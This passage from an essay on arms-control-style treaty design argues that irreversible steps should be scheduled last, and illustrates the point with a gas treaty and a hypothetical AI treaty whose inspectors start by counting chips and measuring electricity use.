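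A good annex lets reviewers with little time concentrate on what the parties could not easily correct later, including the withdrawal clause and any duty to destroy equipment or reveal secrets. Negotiators can help by scheduling permanent steps last. The gas treaty could require factories to shut their valves in the first year and dismantle the equipment only in the third, after experts had tested the monitoring network. Under an AI treaty, inspectors could begin by counting chips and measuring electricity use, and read companies' training code only if reviewers found the simpler checks inadequate.
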